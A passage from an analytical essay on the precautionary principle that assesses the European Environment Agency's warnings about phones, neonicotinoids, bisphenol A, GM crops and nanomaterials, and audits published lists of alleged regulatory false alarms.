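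Le Menestrel and Rode suggest assurance bonds, under which a company commits money in advance to cover damage. The European Environment Agency also wants better legal protection for scientists who raise early warnings, because many of those in its cases lost funding, were barred from publishing or faced legal threats.

### Do the cases support the lessons?

The cases give a strong account of how delay happens. They describe the steps by which a warning went unheeded, and the same obstacles recur in different countries, industries and decades. They cannot show how often warnings turn out to be right, because the editors chose hazards already known to be real, which is selection on the outcome.

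Suppose that 1,000 products attracted credible warnings during the twentieth century, and that these 14 were the only disasters. Only 1.4 per cent of warnings would then have preceded a disaster, even though every disaster had a warning. If only 20 products had attracted warnings, the figure would be 70 per cent and a policy of acting on every warning would be far more attractive, yet the 14 case histories would be the same.

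The same problem weakens a newer argument from the European Environment Agency, which observes that the known harm from a hazard tends to grow as research continues, as it did for asbestos and lead, and concludes that regulators should expect the same of new hazards. A suspicion that shrank on closer study, as the one about saccharin did, would not have qualified as one of the agency's cases.

BSE allows a comparison between two countries, which tests the value of early action more directly than another history of delay could. In the mid-1970s, American and British officials had the same research on scrapie and its possible link to a fatal human brain disease. The United States barred scrapie-infected animals from human food and animal feed, while Britain did not. The European Environment Agency says only that the American ban "may have helped" the country to avoid BSE. That caution is right,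 since the two countries' farming differed in other ways.

Some of the lessons are also hard to follow before the outcome is known, because most of them call for learning more, while the last is against waiting for more knowledge. The European Environment Agency reports that at the Great Lakes, intensive research kept adding possible causes for the collapse of bird populations, which made it harder to justify action against any one chemical. It also reports that Canadian researchers found their model of fish stocks became less predictable as they added biological data. The Agency says that restricting the wrong chemical is not precautionary, but that officials may legitimately keep a restriction while they find out whether they have restricted the wrong chemical.

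The advice to listen to workers has a similar difficulty. Some asbestos workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at the company Christmas party as proof that the dust was harmless. Lucy Deane had warned against that reasoning in 1898. The editors sensibly accept that lay knowledge needs the same scrutiny as expert knowledge, but deciding whom to believe is still hard.

The most important phrase in the lessons, "reasonable grounds for concern", is also the vaguest. A legislature can make it more precise by setting a standard of proof in advance. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law let regulators act on a scientific suspicion of risk, while manufacturers had to establish safety beyond reasonable doubt. Regulators can apply a rule like that at the time they have to decide, though it will also restrict many harmless chemicals.

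### Reviews, and the cost of too much precaution

Friendly publications did little to test the argument. The trade publication edie reported on the first volume under the headline *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, and The Pump Handle, an American public health blog, repeated the aims of the second.

The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of much environmental regulation, called the 2013 volume "highly political" in a review on the Cambridge Network website. It quoted the preface by the agency's director, Jacqueline McGlade, who wrote of "something profoundly wrong with the way we are living today". The complaint about tone is fair, but it doesn't affect the accuracy of the case histories, and the Alliance accepted that the main concerns in the 2001 volume had proved justified. Its better points were about particular judgements. It objected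 that the volume treats the scare over the MMR vaccine as unsettled, when the science behind the scare was very poor and the drop in vaccination exposed children to dangerous diseases. It also argued that some justified bans went too far, for example by making householders who replace old ceilings treat coatings with a trace of asbestos as if they were the truly hazardous material.

The editors conceded in 2001 that precaution can go too far. They wrote in the European Environment Agency's closing chapter that it can deprive society of innovations and lines of scientific inquiry, and that none of the twelve lessons removes the dilemma of deciding under uncertainty. Harremoës repeated the point about these losses at the launch, edie reported. But the volume did not establish how large they were. Of the four questions, the authors struggled most with the one about costs and benefits, partly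 because few of them were economists. The editors also doubted that anyone could credibly reduce the pros and cons to a single figure.

By 2013 the agency was more confident, although it still had no such figure. It concluded that more false alarms would be a price "well worth paying" for avoiding harm. Its main argument was that a government can lift a mistaken restriction, and society will have lost only some time in enjoying the product, whereas extinctions and persistent pollution are permanent. This is persuasive for a chemical like PCBs, but much less so for a vaccine or a medicine, because the deaths of people waiting for one are also permanent.

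## How have the agency's unresolved warnings turned out?

Some chapters of the 2013 *Late lessons* volume warned about hazards whose outcomes were not yet known. These chapters are a fairer test of how often warnings prove right than the historical cases are. Five of the hazards are mobile phones, neonicotinoid insecticides, bisphenol A, genetically modified (GM) crops and engineered nanomaterials.

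The European Environment Agency was more certain about some of the five warnings than others. It acknowledged that there was often little science on phones, GM crops and nanotechnology, but it classed bisphenol A with leaded petrol as a false negative, a case where there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

### Mobile phones and brain tumours

The European Environment Agency first warned about mobile phones in 2007. In 2009 it called the evidence of head tumours "still very limited, and much contested", but stronger than before. It advised people, especially the young, to keep phones away from their heads by texting or using hands-free sets. It also wanted warning labels, more research (perhaps paid for by a levy on phones) and a review of the exposure limits, which are based on the assumption that radio waves do harm only by heating tissue.

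Hardell, Carlberg and Gee set out the case in *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* in 2013. They were hardly neutral, since Hardell had led the Swedish studies that reported some of the largest risks and Gee worked for the agency that had issued the warning.

Hardell's group asked Swedish brain tumour patients and healthy people about their past phone use. People who had started using a mobile phone more than ten years earlier had 2.5 times the odds of glioma, the main malignant brain tumour (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 3.3). Interphone, a study in 13 countries, found a clear increase only in the heaviest users, who had spent at least 1,640 hours on the phone, or about half an hour a day for ten years. Their odds were 1.4 times normal (1.03 to 1.89). The Interphone researchers disagreed so much about whether this increase was real that the overall results came out four years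 late. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified radiofrequency radiation as "possibly carcinogenic", a category it uses when chance or bias could still explain the evidence.

Both studies relied on memory, and patients looking for a cause may overestimate how much they used the phone. Hardell and colleagues reply that such a bias should have affected every type of tumour, yet they found no consistent increase in meningioma. They also criticise a large Danish study that found no risk, because it counted some 200,000 company subscribers, who were probably heavy users, as unexposed. These points are reasonable, but the Swedish result implies a much larger rise in glioma than has been recorded. If ten years of use multiplied the risk by 2.5, and half of all adults had used phones for that long, glioma would be 75 per cent more common than before. Hardell and colleagues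 argued in 2013 that cancer registries were too unreliable, and latency too long, for national rates to settle the question. That objection is weaker now that most adults in rich countries have used mobile phones for well over ten years and glioma rates have not risen by anything close to 75 per cent.

In 2024 a team led by Ken Karipidis of Australia's radiation protection agency published the systematic review commissioned by the World Health Organization, which covered 63 papers. Mobile phone users had 1.01 times the glioma risk of other people (0.89 to 1.13), and the risk did not rise with years of use or hours of calls. The team had moderate confidence that phones do not cause brain tumours. But a companion review of animal experiments found strong evidence of gliomas and heart tumours in male rats. Those rats received radiation over their whole bodies for much of the day, so they are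 a poor model of somebody making calls.

The evidence in people has not borne out the warning about mobile phones. Governments did little beyond giving advice, and the international exposure limits are still based on heating effects. The advice to use a headset was reasonable anyway, because following it cost almost nothing.

### Neonicotinoids and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that can be applied as a coating on a crop's seed. The growing plant absorbs the chemical and carries it into every part, including the pollen and nectar. French farmers first used one of them, imidacloprid, on sunflowers in 1994, and beekeepers soon reported that bees were failing to return to their hives or hovering outside them, disoriented. Maxim and van der Sluijs report in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees* that the affected apiaries lost 40 to 70 per cent of their sunflower honey, whereas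 yields had previously varied by about 10 per cent.

The manufacturer, Bayer, thought coated seeds posed no risk to bees. Its method could not detect less than 10 parts per billion of imidacloprid in a plant, and the French agriculture ministry told scientists they need not look for less. A more sensitive study in 1999 found 3.3 parts per billion in sunflower pollen and 1.9 in nectar. The official tests were also designed for sprays, which kill bees quickly, and not for small doses that might stop a bee finding its way home. Maxim and van der Sluijs therefore advised regulators to check whether their tests suit a new kind of product, and to develop tests for long-term effects, non-lethal effects and effects on whole colonies.

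France had already banned imidacloprid on sunflower seed in 1999 and on maize seed in 2004, but the effects of the first ban are hard to interpret. In a sample of beekeepers in western France, the sunflower honey harvest was normal in 1994, fell to 58 per cent of that level in 1998, and kept falling after the ban, to 43 per cent in 2001. This could mean that imidacloprid was not the main cause, but farmers were still using it on maize, which flowers at the same time, and using another insecticide, fipronil, on sunflowers. Imidacloprid also stayed in the soil, and untreated sunflowers took it up a year later. After 2004 a beekeepers' union reported that the high summer losses in intensively farmed areas had stopped, although about 30 per cent of colonies in one survey died in the winter of 2007–08. France had no reliable national count of bee deaths to settle the matter.

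There was less doubt about an accident in Germany in 2008. Dust from maize seed badly coated with clothianidin, another neonicotinoid, poisoned about 12,000 bee colonies, according to Forster (2012), in *Risk mitigation measures for seed treatments using neonicotinoids*.

Early in 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found high acute risks to bees from some uses of three neonicotinoids, and large gaps in the data on long-term risks. In April, 15 member states voted to restrict the three pesticides, eight voted against and four abstained. The European Commission went ahead with the restrictions, and in 2018 the EU banned all outdoor use of the three after EFSA concluded that most such uses put honeybees or wild bees at risk.

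Field studies since then have given mixed results for honeybees and worse ones for wild bees. The largest recent study, published in 2024, placed 316 bumblebee colonies at 106 farm sites in eight European countries. Colonies did worse where their pollen contained more pesticides. That finding covers many chemicals, so it supports the complaint about inadequate testing more than the case against neonicotinoids.

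Evidence has since confirmed the warning that seeds coated with neonicotinoids can harm bees and that official tests were missing this harm. It is still unclear how much these insecticides have contributed to honeybee losses overall, because mites, viruses and poor nutrition also kill colonies.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make hard clear plastic and the linings of food cans, and small amounts leak into food. In the 1930s Charles Dodds, who later helped create DES, found that it acts as a weak oestrogen. Gies and Soto, in *Bisphenol A*, warned that it might harm unborn and young children at doses far below the official limit, which was then 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. They listed more than 40 animal studies that reported effects at or below that limit. They advised ending the uses that bring BPA into close contact with people through food or the environment.

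The regulators had dismissed most of these studies as too small, poorly analysed or inconsistent. They relied instead on a few large studies that followed official test guidelines. Gies and Soto objected that those studies measured traditional outcomes such as litter size and could miss subtle hormonal effects. They also suspected that funding had biased the results. Of the studies published by 2004, 94 of the 104 with government funding reported harm, but none of the 11 with industry funding did. This difference does not show which group was wrong, and academic journals may also have preferred studies that found an effect.

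European limits have since fallen a long way, but to different levels. Britain's expert committee on toxic chemicals in food compared the assessments and sided with Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, against EFSA (COT, 2026).

| Assessment | Effect behind the limit | Daily limit (micrograms per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2010 | General toxicity in rats | 50 |
| EFSA, 2015 | Heavier kidneys in mice | 4 |
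| EFSA, 2023 | More Th17 immune cells in mice | 0.0002 |
| BfR, 2023, adopted by COT in 2026 | Lower sperm count in rats | 0.2 |

EFSA and the BfR published limits for BPA a thousandfold apart in the same month, partly because they disagree about what counts as harm. Th17 cells help to cause inflammation, and people with asthma or psoriasis may have too many. EFSA therefore treated an increase in these cells as a sign of likely disease. The BfR and COT accept that BPA raises the number of Th17 cells in mice, but point out that nobody has shown that this causes illness at the doses people receive. They preferred to base the limit on a final effect, reduced sperm count. EMA, the EU's medicines regulator, also objected to EFSA's reliance on an intermediate effect.

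Most of the rest of the gap comes from how each agency calculated its limit. EFSA started from a dose of 0.53 micrograms in mice and multiplied it by 0.0155, because mice and people process BPA differently, to get a human dose of 0.0082. It then divided by a safety factor of 50 and rounded the result up to 0.0002. The BfR started from doses of 26 and 50 micrograms in two rat studies. Its conversion factors, based on different mouse data, ranged from 0.2 to 1.55, or 13 to 100 times EFSA's. It also replaced the single safety factor with a range of probabilities and chose a limit meant to protect 99 per cent of people with 95 per cent confidence.

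The US FDA kept its older view that BPA has no adverse effect in rodents below 5,000 micrograms. It looked at four studies of sperm and testes and gave more weight to the two that found no harm, while the BfR based its limit on the two that found harm.

Typical consumers of all ages would exceed EFSA's 2023 limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so EFSA called BPA in food "a health concern for consumers across all age groups", as AFP's *EU watchdogs disagree about health risk of Bisphenol A* (2023) reported. Exposure looks much less alarming against the BfR's limit, but older urine tests suggest that the most exposed 5 per cent of German children were taking in at least 0.37 micrograms, nearly twice that limit. Exposure may well have fallen since, and both the BfR and COT want new measurements.

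The EU banned BPA in baby bottles in 2011. In December 2024 it adopted a ban on BPA in all materials that touch food, with 18 months for most companies to comply. The ban also covers similar bisphenols, which is sensible because manufacturers might otherwise have switched to ones with the same problem. Even so, a Dutch review in 2016 found that most alternatives to BPA had not been thoroughly tested for safety.

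Gies and Soto were right that the old limit was too high, judging by every major European assessment since. They also noted that in 2008 some Nordic countries had wanted to rely on studies of animal behaviour, which by their calculation implied a limit of 0.13 micrograms, close to the figure the BfR reached 15 years later from a different effect. Whether BPA has harmed people is still unresolved, and a lower limit does not prove that it has. A 2024 study of 385 Czech men found that those with more BPA in their semen had less mobile sperm, though not fewer sperm, but a study of this kind cannot establish the cause.

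### Genetically modified crops

*Hungry for innovation*, by Quist, Heinemann and colleagues, warned more about how GM crops are farmed than about a poison. Many GM crops can survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Using one weedkiller everywhere favours the weeds that resist it, and farmers then have to spray more or return to older chemicals. Quist and colleagues also argued that patents steer research towards products companies can sell and away from the needs of poor farmers. They recommended cheaper methods such as rotating crops, planting cover crops and using weedkillers selectively.

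The warning about weeds was correct, and more than 50 weed species now have populations that resist glyphosate. But the warning required little foresight, because resistance was already spreading in 2013 and the chapter cites evidence of it.

The chapter also referred to signs that glyphosate harms health, citing a 2012 study by Gilles-Éric Séralini that reported tumours in rats fed GM maize or the weedkiller. The study used only ten rats of each sex per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. The journal retracted it in November 2013 as inconclusive, and another journal republished it the next year. A two-year, EU-funded study of rats fed the same type of maize found no harm. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than other foods, but called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem.

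The claim about poor farmers has not held up well either. In 2014, two German economists pooled 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent on average, with larger gains in developing countries. Much of the gain came from insect-resistant crops, which the chapter's main example does not cover.

In *Sustainable Food and Farming*, Paarlberg counts GM crops among the cases where science did not support public misgivings. This seems right about eating them but too sweeping about growing them. European policy hasn't closely followed this distinction between eating and growing. Since 2015 the EU has let member states ban GM crops for reasons other than safety, and more than half have done so while continuing to import GM animal feed.

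The evidence has borne out the warning about weeds but not the one about health. The preference for small-scale farming over patented seed is partly a matter of values, so no experiment could settle it.

### Engineered nanomaterials

Engineered nanomaterials are particles or fibres smaller than about 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, roughly a thousandth of a hair's width. At that size a familiar substance can react differently or enter cells it otherwise could not. In 2013 the European Environment Agency described nanotechnology as largely unknown but already widespread, and wanted regulators to apply the lessons of the older cases before any harm appeared.

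The most specific concern was about carbon nanotubes, some of which are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. In 2014 IARC classified one type as possibly carcinogenic, based on animal studies, and found too little evidence to classify the others. Since 2020 the EU has required companies to supply separate safety data on the nano forms of their chemicals. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide, a white food colouring that contains some nanoparticles, because EFSA could not rule out damage to DNA. The World Health Organization's food additive experts considered the same question a year later and saw no need for a limit.

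There is no known epidemic of disease from nanomaterials, but that is weak evidence of safety. If some nanotubes do act like asbestos, the cancers might not appear for another twenty or thirty years. Whether nanomaterials are safe is still an open question, and it will probably never have a single answer, because "nanomaterial" describes a size and covers substances with little else in common.

### The tally

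| Warning | Verdict at the end of 2026 | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | Not borne out | More tumours among heavy users in a large study that records phone use before anyone falls ill |
| Neonicotinoids | Borne out for harm to bees | Repeated field trials in which bees near treated crops do as well as others |
| Bisphenol A | Still open | Proof that the immune changes in mice do or don't lead to disease at human doses, and current exposure data |
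| GM crops | Borne out on weeds, not on health | A large, repeated feeding study that finds harm |
| Nanomaterials | Still open | Long-term health records of workers who handle them |

Only two of the warnings have a reasonably clear result. The agency was wrong about phones and right about neonicotinoids. Even if these were a random sample, two cases would be compatible with almost any success rate, from about 1 to 99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

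The score also depends on what counts as a success. Including the resistant weeds and the lower limits for BPA along with the neonicotinoids would give the agency three out of five. But even the neonicotinoids could be excluded, because France had acted on them long before 2013.

All five were famous disputes, and a dispute usually becomes famous because the evidence is mixed and a lot of money is at stake. Warnings that scientists quickly confirmed or dismissed are unlikely to become famous, so even fifty famous cases would give a poor estimate of how often an ordinary early warning is right.

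## How many alleged false alarms were really false?

The European Environment Agency collected hazards that turned out to be real, while other writers have listed alarms they believe were false. The lists of false alarms are the main evidence that precaution often goes wrong, but people who have studied the same alarms disagree about which were false. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is on more than one of those lists, although most experts think it causes lung cancer. Much of the disagreement comes from how the writers chose their cases and what they meant by "false".

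### Four lists of alarms

The best-known list of alleged false alarms is Wildavsky's *But Is It True?* (1995). Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, and his students reviewed the evidence on DDT, acid rain, radon, saccharin, asbestos, global warming and other famous disputes. He found most of the charges false, unproven or negligible, with ozone depletion as the exception. But "unproven" is a weak reason for calling an alarm false, since the link between DES and cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy was unproven until 1971.

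Wildavsky made a broader argument against precaution in an Econlib essay with Adam Wildavsky. They argued that to prevent a harm, officials must know what will happen, how likely it is, and which remedy will not make things worse, and that officials seldom know that much. In their view, a society does better to grow richer, learn from harm when it occurs, and recover. This is a reasonable policy for harms that appear quickly and are reversible, but not for those with a long latency, such as asbestos disease.

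Industry representatives suggested a list to the European Environment Agency, *Facts versus Fears*, by Adam Lieberman and Simona Kwon. The American Council on Science and Health's online version (1997) uses the subtitle as its title, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The council campaigns against what it regards as junk science and has taken money from industry. The list starts with the cranberry scare of 1959, over traces of a weedkiller in the crop. By 2004 it had 27 main entries.

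Lieberman and Kwon included only scares that had attracted wide attention and reached "closure in terms of public and regulatory response". They left out breast implants because that argument was still going on. Under this rule, a scare could count as closed while scientists were still studying it. They also used "unfounded" loosely, since they included scares in which somebody had exaggerated a small risk or failed to compare it with the product's benefits.

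The sociologist Allan Mazur selected his cases more carefully. He used 31 controversies from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled for a 1977 book, so he could not pick cases to suit his conclusion. He also had 30 to 50 years of hindsight. *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks*, a Resources for the Future notice of a seminar he gave, lists asbestos, thalidomide, oral contraceptives and the flavouring MSG among the cases. Mazur counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, whether or not any government had acted on it.

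Mazur judged 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) valid and 13 mistaken, according to *Resources* magazine's review of his 2004 book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He also looked for signs that could have distinguished the two at the start. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were true more often than those that arrived amid other scares. The amount of news coverage was unrelated to whether a warning proved true.

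These signs are plausible, but Mazur found and illustrated them using the same 31 cases, so they need testing on others. DDT also fits them badly, because Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* made the pesticide notorious in 1962, wrote as a journalist and a citizen, soon after the cranberry and thalidomide alarms. Mazur's hit rate is probably the best figure in this literature, although it applies only to warnings that became public controversies.

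### Twenty-six alarms, none of them "accurate"

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong reached a much more sweeping conclusion. They wanted to predict how the alarm over global warming would turn out, so they looked for similar alarms in the past. They found 71 candidates through literature searches and suggestions from experts, and kept 26 (Green 2011, *The Global Warming Alarm*). Each alarm had to involve forecasts that people's effects on the physical environment would cause human catastrophe. Experts, politicians and the media had to have endorsed it, and someone had to have called for strong action.

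The two men separately scored every forecast +1 if it was accurate, 0 if the predicted effect turned out to be minor or absent, and −1 if it was wrong in direction. Armstrong, Green and Soon (2011) reported the results to a US congressional committee in *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm*. None of the 26 forecasts had been correct. Governments had intervened in 23 of the cases. None of these interventions had been effective, and 20 had caused harm.

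The 26 include asbestos and lung disease, lead in petrol, CFCs and the ozone layer, second-hand smoke, and mad cow disease. It is very hard to see how anyone could score all of these as inaccurate, or how removing lead from petrol could count as ineffective when Americans' blood lead fell so quickly. Green partly explained this in The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, where he called an alarm false if it was completely wrong or if the remedy did much more harm than the problem. But a remedy can do much more harm than the problem even when the hazard is real, so a list that counts both kinds of alarm as "false" cannot show how often the hazard was imaginary. Armstrong and colleagues described their findings as preliminary, and they had published descriptions of only nine cases.

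The statistician Andrew Gelman knew two of the subjects well and disputed the scores for both. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) pointed out that a score of −1 for electrical wiring and cancer would mean that wiring prevents cancer, when the consensus is that it has no effect. Radon also got −1, although experts attribute several thousand extra US cancers a year to it. Green and Armstrong also scored radon policy as harmful, though it consisted mainly of advising people to test their homes and fix those with high readings, which Gelman thought most observers would consider good value. He liked the general method but said Green and Armstrong would have to scrap their work and start again.

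The method's prediction about global warming has not done well either. Armstrong forecast that temperatures would stay at their 2007 level, but 2024, an unusually hot year, was about 0.6°C warmer. The rate of warming he bet against implied a rise of about 0.5°C by then.

### The audit of 88 cases

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked the claims on lists like these one by one. They found 88 alleged false positives by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and by interviewing experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most came from the books by Wildavsky, Mazur, and Lieberman and Kwon, and from *Junk Science Judo* by the commentator Steven Milloy. Hansen and Tickner updated the audit for the second *Late lessons* volume.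 Hansen also helped to edit that volume, so he was checking complaints about a policy that his publisher supported.

A case had to pass two tests to count as a false positive. First, regulators had to have suspected that an activity posed a risk and taken measures to reduce it. Measures included bans, restrictions and warning labels, but not decisions to do more research or to put a chemical on a list of concerns. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. Hansen and colleagues took that phrase from a scale devised for the UN's climate panel, where it means 67 per cent or more. They published no percentage for any of the 88 cases, so they used the figure to guide their judgement, not as a measurement.

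They looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there was no recent one, they used reviews by national bodies such as the FDA or the Royal Society. They turned to journals only if they found neither. When expert bodies disagreed, they normally rejected the claim that a case was a false positive, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

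This procedure is sensible, but it makes "unresolved" the default verdict, since one dissenting panel may be enough to keep a case open. Hansen and Tickner defend their caution by noting that IARC had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. IARC has since abolished that category. If regulators had to wait for such a verdict before calling a restriction a mistake, they could almost never do so.

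Counting the entries in the 2013 list gives these totals.

| Verdict | Cases | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 32 | Uncertain hazard or exposure, or disputed evidence | Acrylamide in food |
| Real risk | 28 | A hazard, and people or nature exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | An alarm, but no binding action | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Risk too narrowly defined | 7 | The critic ignored another hazard of the same thing | Hair dyes |
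| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk creates or enlarges another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both parts of the definition | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were food irradiation, the 1976 US swine flu vaccination programme, and the US government's response to a maize disease called southern corn leaf blight.

Hansen and Tickner accepted few of the false alarms alleged in earlier lists. Of the 28 entries they trace to Lieberman and Kwon, they accepted two as false positives, judged six to be real risks and left nine unresolved. They accepted none of the seven they trace to Wildavsky, and judged five to be real risks. One of the five was acid rain, which Wildavsky had thought little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme's 1996 report supported him on most forests, which showed no known damage, but found that acid deposition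 had harmed high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern states.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle, but their count doesn't support so broad a conclusion. The 88 cases are complaints, so finding four false positives among them shows how few complaints met a strict definition, not how often regulators are wrong when they act on a suspicion. In *Regulatorisch Falsch Positive*, a talk hosted by Germany's risk assessment institute, Greiner (2023) compares regulatory decisions to diagnostic tests. A test's false-positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. The equivalent for regulation would be the share of harmless products that regulators restrict, which nobody can work out from a list of complaints.

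The definition also excludes much of what the critics complained about. Hansen and colleagues first described the worry as over-regulation of minor risks as well as regulation of non-existent ones, but only a non-existent risk can pass their second test. They would count a very expensive rule against a tiny hazard as a response to a real risk.

### Cox's objection

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst whose clients have included industry groups, thought an audit of this kind was an excellent idea but disliked how Hansen's team had done it. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they had called many risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. The team had sometimes counted a risk as real because scientists knew of no safe dose, or because a study had found an ambiguous association between a product and a disease. If these criteria could classify even a non-existent risk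 as real, he argued, that might explain why the team found so few false positives.

He also complained that they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The Wildavskys' essay describes one such assumption. Officials setting a factory's emissions limit may imagine a person who lives within 200 metres of the plant for seventy years and stays outdoors all day. The resulting estimate helps them set a safe limit, but it is not evidence that anybody has fallen ill.

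Some of the 28 real risks look weak. In 1990 the makers of Perrier recalled their mineral water because it contained up to about 20 parts per billion of benzene, four times the American limit for drinking water. Benzene causes leukaemia and people drank the water, so the case passes the test of hazard and exposure. But the dose was thousands of times smaller than the doses that harmed factory workers, and the FDA saw no immediate danger.

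Times Beach, a Missouri town that the government evacuated because of dioxin in its soil, is closer to the middle between a real alarm and a false one. Dioxin is a proven carcinogen, but the federal safety level for soil was calculated by assuming that toddlers swallowed ten grams of soil a day, about fifty times the figure the EPA later used. The official who had recommended the evacuation said in 1991 that it had been unnecessary.

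Two other entries are harder to defend. MSG seems to give some people a brief headache or numbness if they take three grams or more without food, but a typical serving contains less than half a gram. Homocysteine, a substance in the blood, is listed as a real cause of clogged arteries, but large trials published in 2006 found that lowering it with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. It also isn't a product or activity that anyone could have regulated.

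But most of the 28 survive Cox's objection easily. They include ozone depletion, PCBs, second-hand smoke and lung cancer, formaldehyde, and aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mould. Moving the weak entries to "unresolved" would not add any false positives, because a false positive requires good evidence of no harm. Cox showed that the count of real risks was too high, but he did not show that many of those cases were false alarms.

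Hansen's team replied in the same issue of the journal, and Hansen and Tickner returned to the question in 2013. They conceded that reading the scientific literature is partly subjective, and that other researchers might sort the cases differently or find a different number of false positives. In response, they tried to make their method transparent enough for others to repeat. They remained confident that genuine false positives were rare because they had examined so many cases. Examining many cases reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but it does not help if the same rule keeps every doubtful case from being counted as a false positive.

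### Irradiated food, nuclear power and other hard entries

Irradiating food kills bacteria and insects. The FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and was slow to approve other uses. Hansen and Tickner count this reluctance as a false positive because later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nobody in the United States ordered a new nuclear power station for decades. Hansen and Tickner do not count this halt as a false positive, partly because it was never official.

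The difference is partly defensible. Withdrawing the bacon permission was a binding act, and utilities were giving up on nuclear power before the accident. By September 1974 they had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122. High capital costs, inflation and weak demand for electricity explain much of this. But safety rules can also raise costs, so regulation may have contributed even when utilities abandoned reactors for economic reasons.

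Hansen and Tickner were less consistent about which risks to consider. They rejected the claim that nuclear power was a false alarm because critics had considered too few of its dangers, neglecting radioactive waste. They could not rule out risks to workers or from terrorism with irradiation, so they considered only consumers' health and counted it as a false positive. If they had judged irradiation as they judged nuclear power, they would have classed it among the risks that critics had defined too narrowly, leaving only three false positives.

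Swine flu and corn blight also fit the definition poorly, because it requires regulators to have suspected an activity, and viruses and fungi are not activities. The government responded by vaccinating people and planting more maize, not by restricting anything. Saccharin is the only one of the four cases that fits well.

The list of unregulated alarms also has some surprising entries. It includes Tris, a flame retardant in children's pyjamas, although the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned its use in children's clothing in 1977. A court soon blocked the ban because the commission had not followed the right procedure. IARC now classifies the chemical as probably carcinogenic. The list also includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. Its maker stopped American sales in 1974 at the FDA's request, which was not a binding order, so "unregulated" is correct. But "alarm" is a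 poor word for the case of a device that had caused serious infections and deaths.

An unregulated alarm can also lead to regulation later. Hansen and Tickner classed the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism as an unregulated alarm because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. They wrongly identified the suspected ingredient as thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative that MMR vaccines have never contained. In July 2025 the US health department adopted a recommendation to remove thimerosal from flu vaccines, although large studies had already found no link between thimerosal and autism. This looks like an ordinary false positive, except that the reassuring evidence came before the decision.

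A feared risk can be real even when it is part of a risk-risk trade-off. The fear that nitrites in bacon cause cancer, which Lieberman and Kwon dismissed, seems to have been justified. A complete ban might have increased botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning that nitrites help to prevent. Instead of banning nitrites, American officials in 1978 required bacon makers to use less of them and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the formation of cancer-causing nitrosamines. The change was inexpensive, and within a year nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. In 2015 IARC classified processed meat as carcinogenic to humans, with nitrosamines among the likely reasons.

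### Four unresolved cases on newer evidence

The 32 unresolved cases matter most, because they could eventually support either side. Some would be classified differently today than they were in the audit. Mobile phones, for example, would probably now count as an unregulated alarm.

**Teflon.** The entry is for the claim that Teflon causes health problems in people. There is still little evidence that normal use of an intact non-stick pan harms anyone. But for decades manufacturers made the coating using PFOA, a chemical that IARC classified as carcinogenic to humans in 2023. A panel of scientists studied people who lived near a DuPont plant in West Virginia, and by 2012 it had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

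**Mad cow disease.** Hansen and Tickner left open the link between BSE in cattle and variant CJD, a fatal brain disease in people. This was odd even in 2013, because the European Environment Agency had treated BSE as a proven hazard twelve years earlier. BSE belongs with the real risks, because experts generally accept infected beef as the main source of variant CJD, which has killed 178 people in Britain.

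The FDA banned cyclamate sweeteners in 1969 after rats fed a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours. In 1985 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that cyclamate did not appear to cause cancer by itself, though it might help other substances to do so. The World Health Organization's food additive experts had already set an acceptable daily intake. The EU allows cyclamates in food, but the US still bans them. Hansen and Tickner gave priority to international reviews, so they could reasonably have counted cyclamates as a fifth false positive. The evidence for doing so was available when they first published.

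**Breast implants.** In 1992 the FDA restricted silicone implants, mainly to women having reconstructive surgery, because the makers had not shown that the implants were safe. The main fear was that leaking silicone caused diseases of the immune system. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence of this, and in 2006 the FDA lifted the restrictions. In 2018 a study of almost 100,000 women linked implants to higher rates of some of these diseases, but the FDA criticised its methods.

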